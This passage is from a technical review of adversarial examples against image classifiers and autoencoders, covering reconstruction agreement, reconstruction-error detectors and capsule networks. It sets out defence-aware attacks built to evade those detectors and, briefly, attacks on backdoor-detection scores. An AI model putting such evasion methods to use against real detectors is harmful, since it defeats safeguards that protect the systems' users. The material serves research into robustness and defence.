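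DINOv2 therefore detects changes in an image's content much better than pixel distance does. But like the other scores, it measures fidelity to the input. None of the formulas contains the predicted class, so a low score shows that the reconstruction differs from the input but not what it now depicts. Chen and colleagues expect backdoored representations to produce either the attacker's chosen class or meaningless images. A detector can treat both as suspicious, but only the first counts as a match in an agreement rate. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Reconstruction-based Semantic Inconsistency* (2024) also measures fidelity, because it compares the meaning of an input with that of its reconstruction, using features learned for the purpose.

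A high fidelity score is more informative than a low one, because a reconstruction that closely resembles the input usually shows the original class. In *Learning from Attacks* (2022), PGD cut a classifier's accuracy from about 80% to about 0.17%, while the same images raised a variational autoencoder's loss by at most 16.41%. The reconstructions kept their shapes, outlines and colours, and people saw almost no difference between them and reconstructions of clean images. High fidelity alongside almost entirely wrong predictions suggests that the classifier and the autoencoder disagreed.

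A score can also favour a decoder trained to improve that score or a similar one. Teterwak and colleagues showed four people pairs of reconstructions from two decoders and asked which was closer to the original photograph. The participants chose the newer decoder's picture 87.5% of the time, yet LPIPS slightly favoured the older decoder, with a distance of 0.3092 against 0.3138 for the newer one. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the older decoder's training, which minimised a loss very similar to LPIPS. Pixel error can likewise favour any autoencoder trained to reduce it.

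An attacker can also target the score. When Chen and colleagues used PGD to raise the DINOv2 similarity between backdoored images and their reconstructions, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.78. Adding random noise to the attacked images raised it to 0.90.

A reference encoder can help measure agreement if it is used to assign a class to each reconstruction. The experimenter averages the encoder's features over clean reconstructions of each digit, then finds which digit's average is closest to the features of an attacked image's reconstruction. The experimenter can then compare that digit with the classifier's prediction. This makes the encoder part of a separately trained classifier, which needs the same checks for errors and transferred attacks as any other.

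### Controls

An agreement rate applies only to the perturbation budget at which it was measured. A larger budget lets the attack succeed on more images and push each of them further past the class boundary. In one of the MNIST models that Maggipinto and colleagues tested, accuracy fell from 94% on clean images to 14% at a budget of 0.075 and 5% at 0.3. Most images had already flipped at 0.075, a quarter of the largest budget, so the rest of the budget largely made the wrong predictions more confident.

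An attack that barely crosses the decision boundary may leave the reconstruction almost unchanged, so a sweep over ε should be accompanied by a sweep over attack confidence, measured, for example, as the gap between the predicted class's logit and the next highest. Following the same images through the sweep prevents newly flipped images from changing the agreement rate.

Useful budgets also have an upper limit, because a large enough change alters what people see. Yang and colleagues give 85/255, a third of the pixel range, as a max-norm change that doesn't affect how people read an MNIST digit. The limit is lower for colour photographs. Human judges can identify the attacked inputs that look like the predicted class, so that the experimenter can count them separately.

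The choice of target class also affects measured agreement. An untargeted attack tends to find whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, often one that looks like the original. A reconstruction halfway between a 4 and a 9 can then count as agreement because of a few pixels. Choosing targets at random forces the attack to try less similar pairs, such as 4 and 0. This only partly solves the problem, because attacks on similar pairs may succeed more often. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, found that the success of an attack on both the classifier and the reconstruction depended strongly on how similar the two classes looked. Reporting the rate for each pair of classes and then averaging over pairs keeps pairs that are easy to attack from dominating the result.

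Clean images that the classifier gets wrong are a useful comparison. If their reconstructions show the predicted class as often as those of attacked images do, agreement is a general feature of the model's mistakes. Teterwak and colleagues found that the decoder still faithfully reproduced clean images that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. They took this to mean that the classifier's decision boundaries were misplaced but its representation of the image was sound.

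Agreement can also happen by chance. In the invented example, 750 reconstructions showed a wrong digit. If those digits were unrelated to the predictions and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 83 would match, giving a chance rate of 8.3%. Real decoders and classifiers make some mistakes more often than others, which raises the chance rate. If 60% of the predictions were 8 and, independently, 60% of the reconstructions looked like 8, then 36% would match on that digit alone. A better baseline pairs each reconstruction with the predicted class of another attacked image from the same original class and counts the matches. Separate tests can show how much of a reconstruction comes from the decoder prior.

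Adding random noise of the same size as the attack gives a different baseline, which shows how much the reconstruction changes under any disturbance. *Adversarial examples for generative models* included this control on MNIST and found no significant change in the reconstructions. Randomness in decoding can also change the reconstruction. That study decoded the mean latent vector instead of a random draw, which makes the result repeatable. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder takes random noise as an extra input, and new noise changed the reconstruction more for a standard classifier than for a robust one. With such a decoder, the experimenter should judge several reconstructions of each attacked image.

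### What published studies report

Much of the published evidence for agreement consists of selected pictures. Maggipinto and colleagues show examples but give no agreement rate, and Tu and colleagues do the same for their bag example. Yang and colleagues also illustrate the effect with example pairs. For attacks on ImageNet classifiers, Teterwak and colleagues show only pictures, chosen from images on which attacks succeeded against both the standard and the robust model. *DARCCC* also relies on pictures, but it drew some of them at random from the successful attacks, so those were not picked for being striking.

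*Adversarial examples for generative models* comes closest to reporting an agreement rate. It gives results for all 90 pairs of an original MNIST digit and a different target digit, using a VAE-GAN (a variational autoencoder whose training also penalises unrealistic pictures) with a classifier added afterwards. The attacks made the classifier predict the target digit almost every time, but on average across the pairs, about 22% of the reconstructions showed the target digit, 48% the original and 30% another digit.

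Those figures use the attacked classifier as the judge, so we can't tell from them how often a person would see agreement. They also vary greatly by target. About 75% of the reconstructions matched the target when it was 0, but none did when it was 4, and most of those reconstructions looked like a 5.

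## Autoencoders trained together with a classifier

In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, an attack that fooled a classifier almost every time made the decoder produce the target digit in only about 22% of cases. The classifier had been added after the autoencoder was trained. Either the decoder's output was hard to control with any attack, or attacking the classifier changed that output in the wrong direction. Attacks on the autoencoder itself help distinguish these explanations and provide a baseline for models whose classifier and decoder are trained together.

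### Attacks without a classifier

*Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* describes an attack that involves no class labels. The attacker picks an original image x and a target image, then looks for a distortion d that gives x + d nearly the same latent representation as the target:

minimise over d: Δ(zₐ, zₜ) + k‖d‖

Here zₐ and zₜ are the latent representations of the altered image and the target image, and Δ measures how far apart they are. The number k sets how heavily distortion is penalized, and every pixel must stay within its valid range. For a plain autoencoder, Δ is the ℓ2 distance, and for a variational one it is the KL divergence between the two latent distributions. The search does not use the decoder. If the two representations match, the decoder reconstructs the target because it receives the same input as it would for the target.

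The experiments used 25 random pairs of images and 100 values of k for each pair, on MNIST digits and house numbers. Distortions of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. With larger distortions, the reconstruction moved closer to the target almost linearly, then levelled off once the two latent representations were almost identical. The digit models were much harder to attack than the house-number models, and variational autoencoders were slightly harder to attack than plain ones.

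In ordinary classifiers, the logit of the wrong class rose in a nearly straight line as the distortion grew, just as the reconstructions had moved. The probability of the wrong class stayed low and then jumped, which made these classifiers seem to behave differently, but the jump comes from the softmax function. With two classes, if the wrong class's logit rises from 4 below the right one to 4 above it in steps of 2, its probability goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%.

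An attack that barely crosses a class boundary flips the label but may leave the reconstruction almost unchanged, partly because a picture changes gradually rather than at a threshold. However, the study never attached a classifier to an autoencoder, so it could not measure agreement between the two.

### Attacks through an added classifier

*Adversarial examples for generative models* compared three ways to steer the same VAE-GAN, which has 50 latent numbers on MNIST. Its weights stayed fixed while a small classifier learned to read digits from the latent vector, reaching 98.05% accuracy on images outside its training set. All three attacks search for an altered image x′ that solves

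minimise over x′: k · distance(x, x′) + attack loss

They differ in the attack loss:

- The classifier attack uses the cross-entropy loss for the target digit.
- The latent attack uses the distance between the latent vector of x′ and a target vector, such as the average latent vector of all the training images of the target digit.
- The output attack uses the autoencoder's own training loss, but compares the decoder's picture with the reconstruction of a target image instead of with the input.

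The latent attack with average target vectors produced the target digit in about 78% of reconstructions, averaged over the 90 pairs of original and target digits, compared with 22% for the classifier attack. Latent attacks also changed the images slightly less, with an average ℓ2 norm of 2.96 compared with 3.36. The difference in success was greatest for the target 4, which the classifier attack never produced and the latent attack produced about 81% of the time. These percentages rely on the attacked classifier to identify the reconstructed digits, but the displayed pictures show the same difference.

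The decoder could therefore draw the target digit from a modestly altered image, and the classifier attack usually failed because it moved the latent vector in the wrong direction. The study found that the classifier sometimes confidently mislabelled latent vectors far from those of real images. Training had not corrected this because the classifier had learned only from the latent vectors of clean digits.

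Attacks on the output gave less consistent results. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, attempts to directly match the target picture only blurred the reconstruction. On MNIST, the output attack on the VAE-GAN worked about as well as the latent attack. On house numbers, only about 5 of 100 reconstructions could pass for the target 0, compared with about 85 for the latent attack. The classifier attack did worst on house numbers, where the experimenters found no setting that made it effective. The evidence from a classifier added afterwards is therefore limited to digits.

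### β-variational classifiers

Maggipinto and colleagues trained the encoder, decoder and classifier together. Their model, the β-variational classifier, extends the variational autoencoder with a term for the correct label y and a different penalty on the latent vector. Its training is meant to maximise

E[ log p(x|z) + log p(y|z) ] − β · | KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) − C |

The first two terms reward a faithful reconstruction and a correct label, both computed from the same latent vector. The last term controls how much information the encoder may record. An ordinary variational autoencoder pays for any divergence from the prior, while this model pays only when the divergence is above or below a chosen capacity, C. The weight β is usually around 1,000, so the divergence stays close to C. Training raises C gradually from zero to its final value. (The published formula has a plus sign before β, which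 would reward a departure from C and not penalise it.)

The encoder is a convolutional network that produces the 100 latent numbers, and the decoder mirrors its structure. The classifier has two hidden layers of 64 units. Maggipinto and colleagues trained the models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 60 epochs. They attacked both sets of models with the same 40-step PGD, but kept the budget to 0.1 or less on Fashion-MNIST.

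In a few displayed images, including the 0 that became a 6, the decoder drew the class that the classifier had wrongly chosen. These images show that agreement can occur in a jointly trained model, but without a count they don't show whether it usually does.

The robustness measurements are more complete. Changing the capacity C had no clear effect on accuracy under attack. Maggipinto and colleagues also tried a sparsity penalty, which adds the absolute values of the classifier's weights to the loss, pushing many of them towards zero. They expected a classifier that used only a few relevant latent numbers to be harder to fool.

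When a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixels, smaller weights limit how far an attacker with a given budget can move it. In this model, however, the classifier's input is a latent vector, while the attacker's budget limits changes to the pixels. The encoder can turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the latent vector, and the penalty does not prevent this. The penalty did not improve robustness, and Maggipinto and colleagues concluded that the encoder's latent vectors were not robust.

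The table gives their results for the weakest sparsity penalty they tested on both data sets, a weight of one millionth. This penalty also gave the best clean accuracy of those they tried on each data set.

| Data set | Budget | Classification accuracy | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 (clean) | 94.0% | – |
| MNIST | 0.075 | 13.6% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 9.9% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 4.7% | 98.8% |
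| Fashion-MNIST | 0 (clean) | 76.4% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.025 | 21.6% | 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 8.4% | 83.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 3.3% | 85.0% |

The classifier was not robust. It classified less than 5% of MNIST images correctly at a budget of 0.3, whereas the adversarially trained network of Mądry and his co-authors classified 89.3% correctly at the same budget. The attacks differed in their details, but not enough to explain the gap.

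The last column comes from a detector that uses only the reconstruction error. Maggipinto and colleagues attacked the training images and fitted a logistic classifier, in effect a threshold, to separate their reconstruction errors from those of clean images. They tested it on a roughly equal mix of clean and attacked test images, so guessing would score about 50%. The detector was right about 98% of the time on MNIST. It did less well on Fashion-MNIST, where the perturbations were smaller. The attacks were meant only to change the label, not to keep the reconstruction error low.

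### Clothing and faces

Tu and colleagues obtained their "bag" reconstructions on Fashion-MNIST from a jointly trained variational autoencoder with the ordinary KL penalty. Their model uses the same training objective as Yang and colleagues' model, and the two papers share several authors. The two reports are therefore best treated as one line of evidence, separate from the work on β-variational classifiers.

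The displayed examples suggest that chance matches could be common. In one set from Yang and colleagues, with one attacked image from each of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes, the classifier labelled six of the ten as "shirt". Among the ten MNIST digits, it labelled four as 8 and three as 2. A decoder that drew a shirt whenever its latent vector was unusual would match many of the Fashion-MNIST predictions, even if its output did not depend on the classifier's prediction. Matches on rarer predictions, such as "bag" for the ankle boot, are harder to explain this way.

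For comparison, Yang and colleagues also trained plain autoencoders, which did not show agreement. The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of model before any defence, to show whether the models with agreement were harder to fool. The max-norm budget was 50/255 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 8/255 for the colour images.

| Images | Autoencoder | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
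| MNIST | Variational | 99.3% | 49.2% | 2.2% | 0% |
| MNIST | Plain | 99.3% | 44.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational | 92.3% | 37.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain | 92.2% | 10.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | Variational | 95.3% | 70.2% | 16.0% | 0.33% |
| SVHN | Plain | 94.0% | 8.9% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational | 91.8% | 54.6% | 17.8% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 91.0% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |

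Under FGSM, the variational models looked much more robust than the plain models on three of the four data sets. On SVHN, they kept 70% accuracy, compared with 9% for the plain models. The advantage shrank under PGD and almost vanished under AutoAttack. Someone who tested these models only with FGSM could have mistaken the attack's failures for robustness and credited that robustness to the link between classifier and decoder.

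Tu and colleagues extended the work to photographs of faces. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for 40 attributes, and trained the classifier to predict the gender label. The attacker could alter only a rectangle of 16 by 32 pixels on the forehead, but could set those pixels to any valid value. They chose the forehead to keep the attack from changing what a person would see in the face.

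The model classified 97.86% of the clean portraits correctly. PGD with 2,048 steps reduced its accuracy to 13.14%, and a variant with momentum reduced it to 6.83%. Both figures are well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes, because the attacks moved most portraits to the other label. In the displayed examples, the reconstructions changed along with the predictions.

The attack leaves the mouth, jaw and hair outside the rectangular patch untouched, so any change to them in the reconstruction must have come through the latent vector. A decoder that only copied the perturbation could not produce such a change. However, agreement is easier to obtain with two classes than with ten. With only one wrong class, every reconstruction that shows the wrong class matches the wrong prediction.

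### Why the reconstruction error rises too

These small variational models show agreement, high vulnerability and a large reconstruction error together, as toy Model A did. Yang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, agreement and high vulnerability imply a large reconstruction error. In that case, the classifier's label always matches what people see in the decoder's picture, and the attack is small enough that people still see the original class in the attacked image.

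Suppose people still see a clean image's original class after any change of size up to τ in some norm. Let r ≤ τ be that image's reconstruction error in the same norm. If an attack of size at most (τ − r)/2 makes the classifier choose the wrong label, the reconstruction must be more than (τ + r)/2 from the attacked image.

The proof is by contradiction. If the reconstruction were within (τ + r)/2 of the attacked image, its distance from the clean image would be at most

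(τ − r)/2 + (τ + r)/2 = τ

People would then see the original class in the reconstruction. Since the classifier's label matches what people see in the reconstruction, the label would be correct and the attack would have failed. For example, with τ = 0.3 and r = 0.1, any successful attack of size 0.1 or less must produce a reconstruction error above 0.2, at least twice the error for the clean image.

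The attacked image still looks like a 0 but the reconstruction looks like a 6, so the two cannot be very close. This explains how reconstruction error could detect so many of the attacks on β-variational classifiers. Real models meet the conditions only roughly. Their labels do not always match their pictures, and one misplaced edge of a pen stroke can cause a large error in a single pixel, which makes r large in the max norm even for a good reconstruction.

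The argument does not work in reverse. A smudged reconstruction also differs greatly from the input, so a high detection rate does not imply a high agreement rate.

Yang and colleagues found that the attacks raised the KL divergence as well as the reconstruction loss, so both parts of the ELBO got worse. The encoder was mapping attacked images to latent vectors that are unusual under the prior. They also trained a model on Fashion-MNIST with only two latent dimensions so that they could plot the movement, and attacks tended to push the vectors into abnormal regions. When an attacked 0 decodes to a 6, its latent vector may therefore lie in a sparsely used region where the classifier and decoder happen to give matching outputs, rather than near the vectors of ordinary 6s. The latent attack on the VAE-GAN targeted the average vector of real images, which is a more typical location.

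### Evidence from natural photographs

Agreement is less common on more varied images. When Yang and colleagues trained their variational model on CIFAR-10, its reconstructions were blurred and only weakly related to the wrong predictions. Some reconstructions appeared to change class under attack, but less often than on digits, clothing and house numbers. The classifier was just as vulnerable, with 0.05% accuracy under AutoAttack. Joint training with a KL penalty is evidently not enough to produce reliable agreement.

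Blur may explain part of the difference. A person can recognise a blurred 6 from its outline, but a blurred deer and a blurred horse look much the same. The background may also contribute. A digit fills most of its image, so drawing the wrong digit changes most of what is visible. In a photograph, much of the reconstruction loss comes from sky, grass and colour, which the encoder can record without identifying the animal. Yang and colleagues also found that attacks shifted the ELBO less distinctly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which they attribute to the more diverse backgrounds.

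Faces are more uniform than the objects in CIFAR-10, and they give further evidence that an attack can move a reconstruction into another recognisable category. Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, attacked variational autoencoders trained on CelebA without using a classifier. Their attack chooses the perturbation δ that moves the latent representation as far as possible:

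maximise over δ: ‖ q(z|x + δ) − q(z|x) ‖₂, with no pixel changed by more than a fixed budget

The budget is necessary because without one the attacker can always increase the latent distance by distorting the image further. An untargeted latent attack in *Adversarial examples for generative models* had no budget and usually failed for this reason.

Ramanaik and colleagues tested 60 portraits each of younger men, younger women, older men and older women. The attack did not specify a target for the latent vector, but it pushed the representations of older women, the smallest group in the data, towards those of other groups. Separate gender and age classifiers then tended to misclassify them. Raising the weight on the KL penalty from 1 to 5 made the reconstructions change less and narrowed the differences between groups. However, many attacked portraits came to resemble those of the majority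 group.

This result suggests that a classifier and an autoencoder may also appear to agree because both learned from the same unbalanced data. If disturbed latent vectors tend to decode to the most common kind of face, and the classifier also favours the common class when its input is unusual, the two will often match. The perturbations in this experiment were deliberately strong enough to see, because autoencoders resist attack better than classifiers do. The results may therefore not apply to the smaller perturbations common in attacks on classifiers.

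More recent work on attacking autoencoders has concentrated on the size of the change rather than the class of the reconstruction. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) describes the usual untargeted attacks as maximising the change in either the latent representation or the output within a fixed perturbation budget. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses such a latent attack to raise the reconstruction error, on the expectation that the largest latent shift will move the image away from anything the decoder can reproduce well. That would produce a poor reconstruction, but not necessarily a recognisable image of another class.

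*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) applies adversarial training to larger models, the variational autoencoders that compress images for latent diffusion models, which generate images in the compressed space. These autoencoders reconstruct natural images far more sharply than the CIFAR-10 model did, so it would be easier to judge which class a reconstruction shows. Measuring agreement would still require a classifier that takes the same latent representation as input, and an attack on that classifier's predicted label.

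## Classifiers that reconstruct each class separately

In the jointly trained models above, the decoder receives the whole latent vector but not the predicted label. A capsule network gives its decoder only the part of the vector that belongs to the predicted class, so the label directly affects the reconstruction. Other classifiers first try to reproduce the image as a member of each class, then predict the class whose reconstruction fits best. Both designs partly build in agreement between prediction and reconstruction, so that agreement is weaker evidence of what the classifier has learned. They may also make the classifier harder to fool.

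### How a capsule network draws one class

A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector instead of a single number. The last layer of a capsule network has one capsule for each class. Capsule k outputs a vector v_k, whose length is the score for class k and whose direction describes how the example looks, such as its pose. The network predicts the class with the longest vector.

The decoder is a small network behind the same kind of mask that Yu and Gao used, so only the winning vector reaches it. If class k wins, the first layer of the decoder computes

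h = ReLU(W_k v_k + b)

where W_k is the block of weights attached to capsule k, b is a set of constants shared by all classes, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Only images of 1s have adjusted the weights attached to the "1" capsule, so an attack that makes that capsule win pushes the picture towards a 1.

However, the mask alone does not make the decoder draw a 1. *DARCCC*, by Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, decoded clean images through each capsule, and usually only the correct capsule gave a sensible picture. The other capsules have shorter vectors, and training never required the decoder to draw from them. An attacker who wants the classifier to predict 1 must lengthen the "1" capsule's vector, which makes it more like the vectors the decoder was trained on. But the attack does not constrain the vector's direction, and a long vector in a direction unlike those used in training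 may decode to a smudge.

### Flagging inputs by reconstruction error

*DARCCC* used the masked decoder to detect attacks. The detector reconstructs each input from the winning capsule and measures the ℓ2 distance between the input and its reconstruction. It flags the input if this distance exceeds that of 95% of clean validation images. The detector therefore wrongly flags about 5% of clean images, and setting it up requires no examples of attacks.

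The experiments compared the capsule network with two convolutional networks (the standard kind of image classifier) with the same number of parameters. In one, the masked version, the last hidden layer has a separate group of neurons for each class, and the decoder receives only the group for the predicted class. In the other, the unmasked version, the decoder receives the whole layer.

In the paper's clearest example of agreement, a 6 and a 9 were both attacked with 1 as the target, and the capsule network's reconstructions looked more like a 1 than the attacked inputs did. Another set of FGSM attacks produced the smudges mentioned earlier, and no capsule gave a recognisable digit. The detector catches both kinds of attack, so, as with the β-variational classifiers, its detection rate doesn't measure agreement.

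### The reconstructive attack

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low. Qin and colleagues, in the first of their two papers on capsule networks, built such a defence-aware attack and called it the reconstructive attack. Each iteration has two stages:

1. δ ← clip( δ + c · β · sign(∇ L(x + δ, y)) )
2. δ ← clip( δ − c · (1 − β) · sign(∇ ‖r − (x + δ)‖₂) )

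The first stage is an ordinary PGD step that increases the classification loss L. The second reduces the distance between the attacked image, x + δ, and its reconstruction from the winning capsule, r. The clip operation keeps the change within the budget, c sets the step size, and β sets the balance between the two aims. The targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen class t in the first stage and uses the reconstruction from that class's capsule in the second. Qin and colleagues also tried minimising both aims in a single loss:

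β · L(x + δ, t) + (1 − β) · ‖r_t − (x + δ)‖₂

The two-stage version was stronger, so they used it throughout. The table compares it with ordinary PGD for randomly chosen targets. In each cell, the first figure is the share of attacked images that the network assigned to the target class, and the second is the share that also went undetected.

| Data set and budget | Network | Ordinary PGD | Reconstructive PGD |
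|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Capsule | 86% / 0% | 50.7% / 33.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Masked convolutional | 95% / 0% | 98.6% / 68.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Unmasked convolutional | 100% / 0% | 95.5% / 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Capsule | 55% / 10% | 53.7% / 29.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Masked convolutional | 89% / 28% | 78.1% / 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Unmasked convolutional | 98% / 19% | 94.6% / 88.4% |
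| House numbers, 0.1 | Capsule | 84% / 46% | 82.0% / 79.2% |
| House numbers, 0.1 | Masked convolutional | 99% / 90% | 99.0% / 97.9% |
| House numbers, 0.1 | Unmasked convolutional | 100% / 86% | 99.5% / 99.3% |

(For the masked network on Fashion-MNIST, the paper also prints 89.8% and 84.4%, but those match its figures for a different, untargeted attack.)

On MNIST, the detector caught every successful PGD attack but missed most of the successful reconstructive ones. The capsule network did better than the others, mainly because its classifier was harder to fool with attacks that kept the reconstruction error low. About two thirds of the successful reconstructive attacks escaped detection on both the capsule network (33.7 out of 50.7) and the masked convolutional network (68.1 out of 98.6).

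The capsule network was not robust, though. Untargeted PGD fooled it on 99% of MNIST images when the attacker ignored the detector. On images of house numbers, the untargeted reconstructive attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 97.5% of the time.

On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 25/255, the attack's success on the capsule network also varied widely between pairs of classes and was highest for pairs that look alike. Its success on the convolutional networks varied much less. Qin and colleagues argue that a good model should be more likely to confuse a shirt with a T-shirt than to confuse a bag with a sweater, and they take this pattern as a sign that capsule networks use features closer to the ones people use.

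The attack could produce some of this pattern, because a picture of the target class can be close to the input only if the two classes look similar. But the convolutional networks were tested with the same attack, so the attack cannot fully explain the pattern. The comparison also relies on a chart of success rates and the researchers' judgment of which clothes look alike, with no separate measure of similarity.

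### When the attacked image itself changes class

Some reconstructive attacks changed the input so much that it no longer looked like its original class. Qin and colleagues randomly sampled images of house numbers that the attack had caused the networks to classify as 0 without being detected. Many of the images from attacks on the capsule network looked like 0s, but this was rare for the convolutional networks.

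Such an image is no longer an adversarial example, because a person would give it the same label as the network. Whether the person and the network give the same label is separate from agreement, which concerns only the reconstruction and the prediction. The table shows how the two differ in three cases from these papers.

| Attacked input looks like | Predicted class | Reconstruction looks like | Result |
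|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Agreement, and the network is wrong |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | No agreement, and the network is wrong |
| 0, after starting as another digit | 0 | 0 | Agreement, and the network is right about what the image now shows |

An attacked image x′ escapes the error detector only if its distance from its reconstruction is at most the detector's threshold, θ. If the reconstruction shows the target class, x′ must therefore lie within θ of a picture of that class. x′ will probably look like the target class too if θ is small, but it can still look like its original class if θ is large. The threshold is set from the reconstruction errors of clean images, so a decoder that reconstructs clean images poorly lets an attacked image differ more from its reconstruction without being detected.

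*DARCCC* had reported similar changes in appearance using a simpler reconstructive attack, but that attack's perturbation budget grew with the number of steps. After 100 steps of 0.01, a pixel could have moved across its whole range, which is enough to draw any digit. The networks can still be compared because they all faced the same attack. On Fashion-MNIST, only the attacks on the capsule network made other clothes look like trousers, though none made a shoe look like trousers.

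### Deflected attacks and the human study

In their second paper, Qin and colleagues deliberately tried to force attackers to change what the image shows. They call an attack "deflected" if the resulting image looks to people like the target class. Their network adds a cycle-consistency loss, which passes the reconstruction back through the classifier and penalises the network if the two predictions differ:

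L_cyc = L( r, f(x) )

Here f(x) is the class predicted for the input, and L(r, f(x)) is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the reconstruction r when f(x) is treated as the correct label. The loss is lower when the network's own prediction for r agrees with f(x), which makes it a circular measure of agreement, as explained earlier.

The system has three detectors and flags an input if any one of them objects:

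- The error detector from the earlier papers flags an input that is too far from its reconstruction.
- The "local best" detector compares the reconstructions from all the class capsules and flags the input if a losing capsule's picture is closest to it.
- The cycle-consistency detector flags the input if the classifier assigns its reconstruction to a different class.

The last of these detectors relies on ordinary attacks breaking the agreement between prediction and reconstruction. In one example from the paper, PGD caused the network to classify a 4 as a 3. The decoder reconstructed the image from the "3" capsule, but the network classified the reconstruction as a 4. Qin and colleagues explain that under such attacks the reconstruction is often blurry or close to the clean image. Their decoder also receives background capsules that are not masked, and these may carry enough information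 about the original image to outweigh the capsule for the predicted class.

To evade all three detectors, the attacker has to restore agreement between the prediction and the reconstruction. Qin and colleagues therefore added the cycle-consistency loss to the second stage of the reconstructive attack and gave it 20 times the weight of the reconstruction error. With perturbations of up to 16/255, this attack fooled the classifier on 69.0% of house numbers, compared with 96.0% for ordinary PGD. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-10, from 49.3% for PGD to 46.8% for this attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

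When the CIFAR-10 detectors wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, 28.9% of the defence-aware attacks fooled the classifier and escaped detection. Against two earlier detectors, about 98% did. Part of the difference comes from attacks that failed to change the label. Of the attacks that did succeed on the capsule network, about 62% went undetected (28.9 out of 46.8). A stronger attack might raise both figures.

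The human study tested whether the undetected attacks had been deflected. Workers recruited online labelled 1,500 house-number images, including clean images and attacks on either the capsule network or an ordinary convolutional network. The attacks included white-box attacks, which use the target network's own gradients, and the black-box attacks described earlier, which are transferred from a substitute network.

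People saw the target class in 69.7% of the black-box attacks that fooled the capsule network and escaped its detectors, compared with 14.3% of successful black-box PGD attacks on the convolutional network. The limit on how much an attack could change an image was the same for both networks, so it does not explain the difference.

In the paper's methods section, the 69.7% is a share of the images that all five people labelled alike, but in the conclusion it is a share of all the undetected black-box attacks. The difference could be large. If only 60% of the images had received unanimous labels, 69.7% of those would be 42% of the total.

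The figure also leaves out most of the attempts, because at most 37% of the black-box attacks on house numbers fooled the capsule network. An attack that really makes a 3 look like an 8 should transfer to other networks more easily than one that relies on a quirk of the substitute, so the successful attacks probably include an unusually large share of deflected ones. Transfer cannot explain the whole gap between 69.7% and 14.3%, because the attacks on the convolutional network also had to transfer. But only the attacks on the capsule network had to get past the detectors too.

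White-box attacks were deflected less often than black-box attacks, so an attacker with full access to the network could more often find an image that escaped detection and still looked like the original digit. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images were harder to identify than clean images but did not reliably resemble the target class. Qin and colleagues illustrate deflection on CIFAR-10 with one selected image per class and a perturbation budget of 25/255, about three times the budget they used to measure detection.

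### One generative model for each class

A capsule network first classifies the image and then draws it. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, reversed this order in a method they call analysis by synthesis. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one on each digit. To classify an image, the model finds the best reconstruction that each autoencoder can produce and then compares their ELBOs. The label follows from Bayes' rule:

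p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) · p(y)

The model uses the ELBO of class y's autoencoder in place of log p(x|y), and p(y) is how common the class is. If all the classes are equally common, the model predicts the class whose autoencoder gives the highest ELBO. That autoencoder was trained only on images of the predicted digit, so its reconstruction will normally show that digit.

Schott and colleagues used the encoders only in training, because an encoder is a neural network that an attacker can fool. At test time, the model evaluates 10,000 random latent vectors for each digit, picks the best one and improves it with 20 steps of gradient descent. This search is feasible because each vector has only eight numbers.

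A simplified version of the model shows why removing the encoder should help. Let d_y(x) be the ℓ2 distance from the image x to the nearest picture that the decoder for class y can produce, and suppose that the classifier predicts the class with the smallest distance. If the attacker adds δ, each of these distances can change by at most ‖δ‖₂. To flip the label, the attacker therefore needs

‖δ‖₂ ≥ ( d_wrong(x) − d_right(x) ) / 2

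If an image of a 6 is 2 away from the nearest picture of a 6 and 5 away from the nearest picture of any other digit, an attack must change it by an ℓ2 norm of at least 1.5. In toy Model A, by contrast, the encoder multiplied a tiny change by 20 before the classifier received it. The bound is only approximate for the real model, because that model also counts the KL term and its search may miss the nearest picture.

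The table gives the accuracy after Schott and colleagues applied every attack they could and kept the most effective one for each image. The attacks in the last column were limited in how many pixels they could change, but not in how much they could change each one. The binarised models first turn every pixel fully black or white.

| Model | Clean | ℓ2 norm up to 1.5 | Max norm up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
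|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Binarised convolutional network | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binarised analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

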